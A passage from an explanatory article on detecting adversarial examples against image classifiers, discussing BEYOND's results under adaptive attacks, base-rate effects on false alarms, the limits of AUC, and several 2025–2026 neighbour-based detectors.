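|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.4% | 13.8% |
| Adversarial training | 96.3% | 94.5% |

With perturbations of up to 8/255, the attack fooled both the ordinary classifier and its detector on 86.2% of the images. Fooling the classifier conflicted with evading the detector, which made the search harder, but a perturbation that did both usually existed. Above 16/255, adaptive attacks defeated the detector completely.

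The 94.5% with adversarial training is probably too high. In another test, He and colleagues added BEYOND to four adversarially trained classifiers and measured between 81.3% and 84.4% under AutoAttack, which ignores the detector. An attacker can use whichever attack works better, so if the two tests count success in the same way, the adaptive test missed many perturbations that work. The detector still helped considerably under AutoAttack, since the classifiers alone scored between 62.2% and 66.2%.

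### When attacks are rare

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. In the 2022 version, He and colleagues report that BEYOND flagged 82.8% of PGD examples on CIFAR-10 at a false-positive rate of 5%. Suppose a service receives a million images, of which 1,000 are attacks of this kind:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 828 | 172 | 1,000 |
| Clean | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
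| All | 50,778 | 949,222 | 1,000,000 |

Only 828 of the 50,778 alarms, or 1.6%, are caused by attacks. If half of all images were attacks, as in many test sets, 94% of alarms would be. Against the adaptive attack on the ordinary classifier, at most 138 of the 1,000 attacks would raise an alarm, and fewer than 0.3% of alarms would be caused by attacks.

If the detector caught 828 attacks, its false-positive rate would have to be about 0.08% for half the alarms to be real. A stricter threshold would also catch fewer attacks, so the rate would have to be lower still. At 0.08%, a test set of 10,000 clean images would produce only about eight false alarms, too few to measure the rate precisely.

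Because AUC averages over all thresholds, it can be high even when a detector fails at low false-positive rates. If 1% of clean images score as more suspicious than every attacked image, and the other 99% score as less suspicious than every attacked image, the AUC is 99%, but the detector catches no attacks at any false-positive rate below 1%.

Missed attacks also matter, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 17.2% chance of passing and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is about 85%. A service could block users after their first alarm, but with a 5% false-positive rate it would soon block many innocent users.

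### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Recent work still uses neighbours and distances in hidden layers to find suspicious inputs. *Killing it with Zero-Shot* (2025) runs a kNN search on extracted features to detect novel images, and reports high AUC and strong resistance to attack. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) uses ResNet features, and its detector matches or beats those based on local intrinsic dimension and Mahalanobis distance against FGSM and BIM attacks on CIFAR-10. Those attacks targeted classifiers, so the results don't show how the detector would do against an attacker who also targets its score.

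Ghosh, Harikumar and Rana (2025), in *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation*, retrain the network slightly for every query. They add a small patch to the query image and train the network to assign the patched image to an extra class. They then add the patch to the training images and rank them by how strongly the network assigns each one to that class. The highest-ranked images are the query's neighbours.

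The method finds similar images, and its experiments cover noisy queries. Ghosh and colleagues prove that small perturbations of the query leave its neighbours unchanged if the retrained network stays fixed. In practice, a perturbed query would lead to a different retrained network, which could rank the training images differently. An attacker could exploit this retraining step, which the proof does not cover.

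*Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* deals more directly with sensitivity, although it doesn't search for neighbours. The method starts from adversarially trained features and creates artificial outliers by sampling from regions where normal features are rare. It then trains a further stage that moves features towards stable points, some for normal images and others for outliers. If an adversarial perturbation shifts an image's features slightly, this stage should bring them back to the same stable point.
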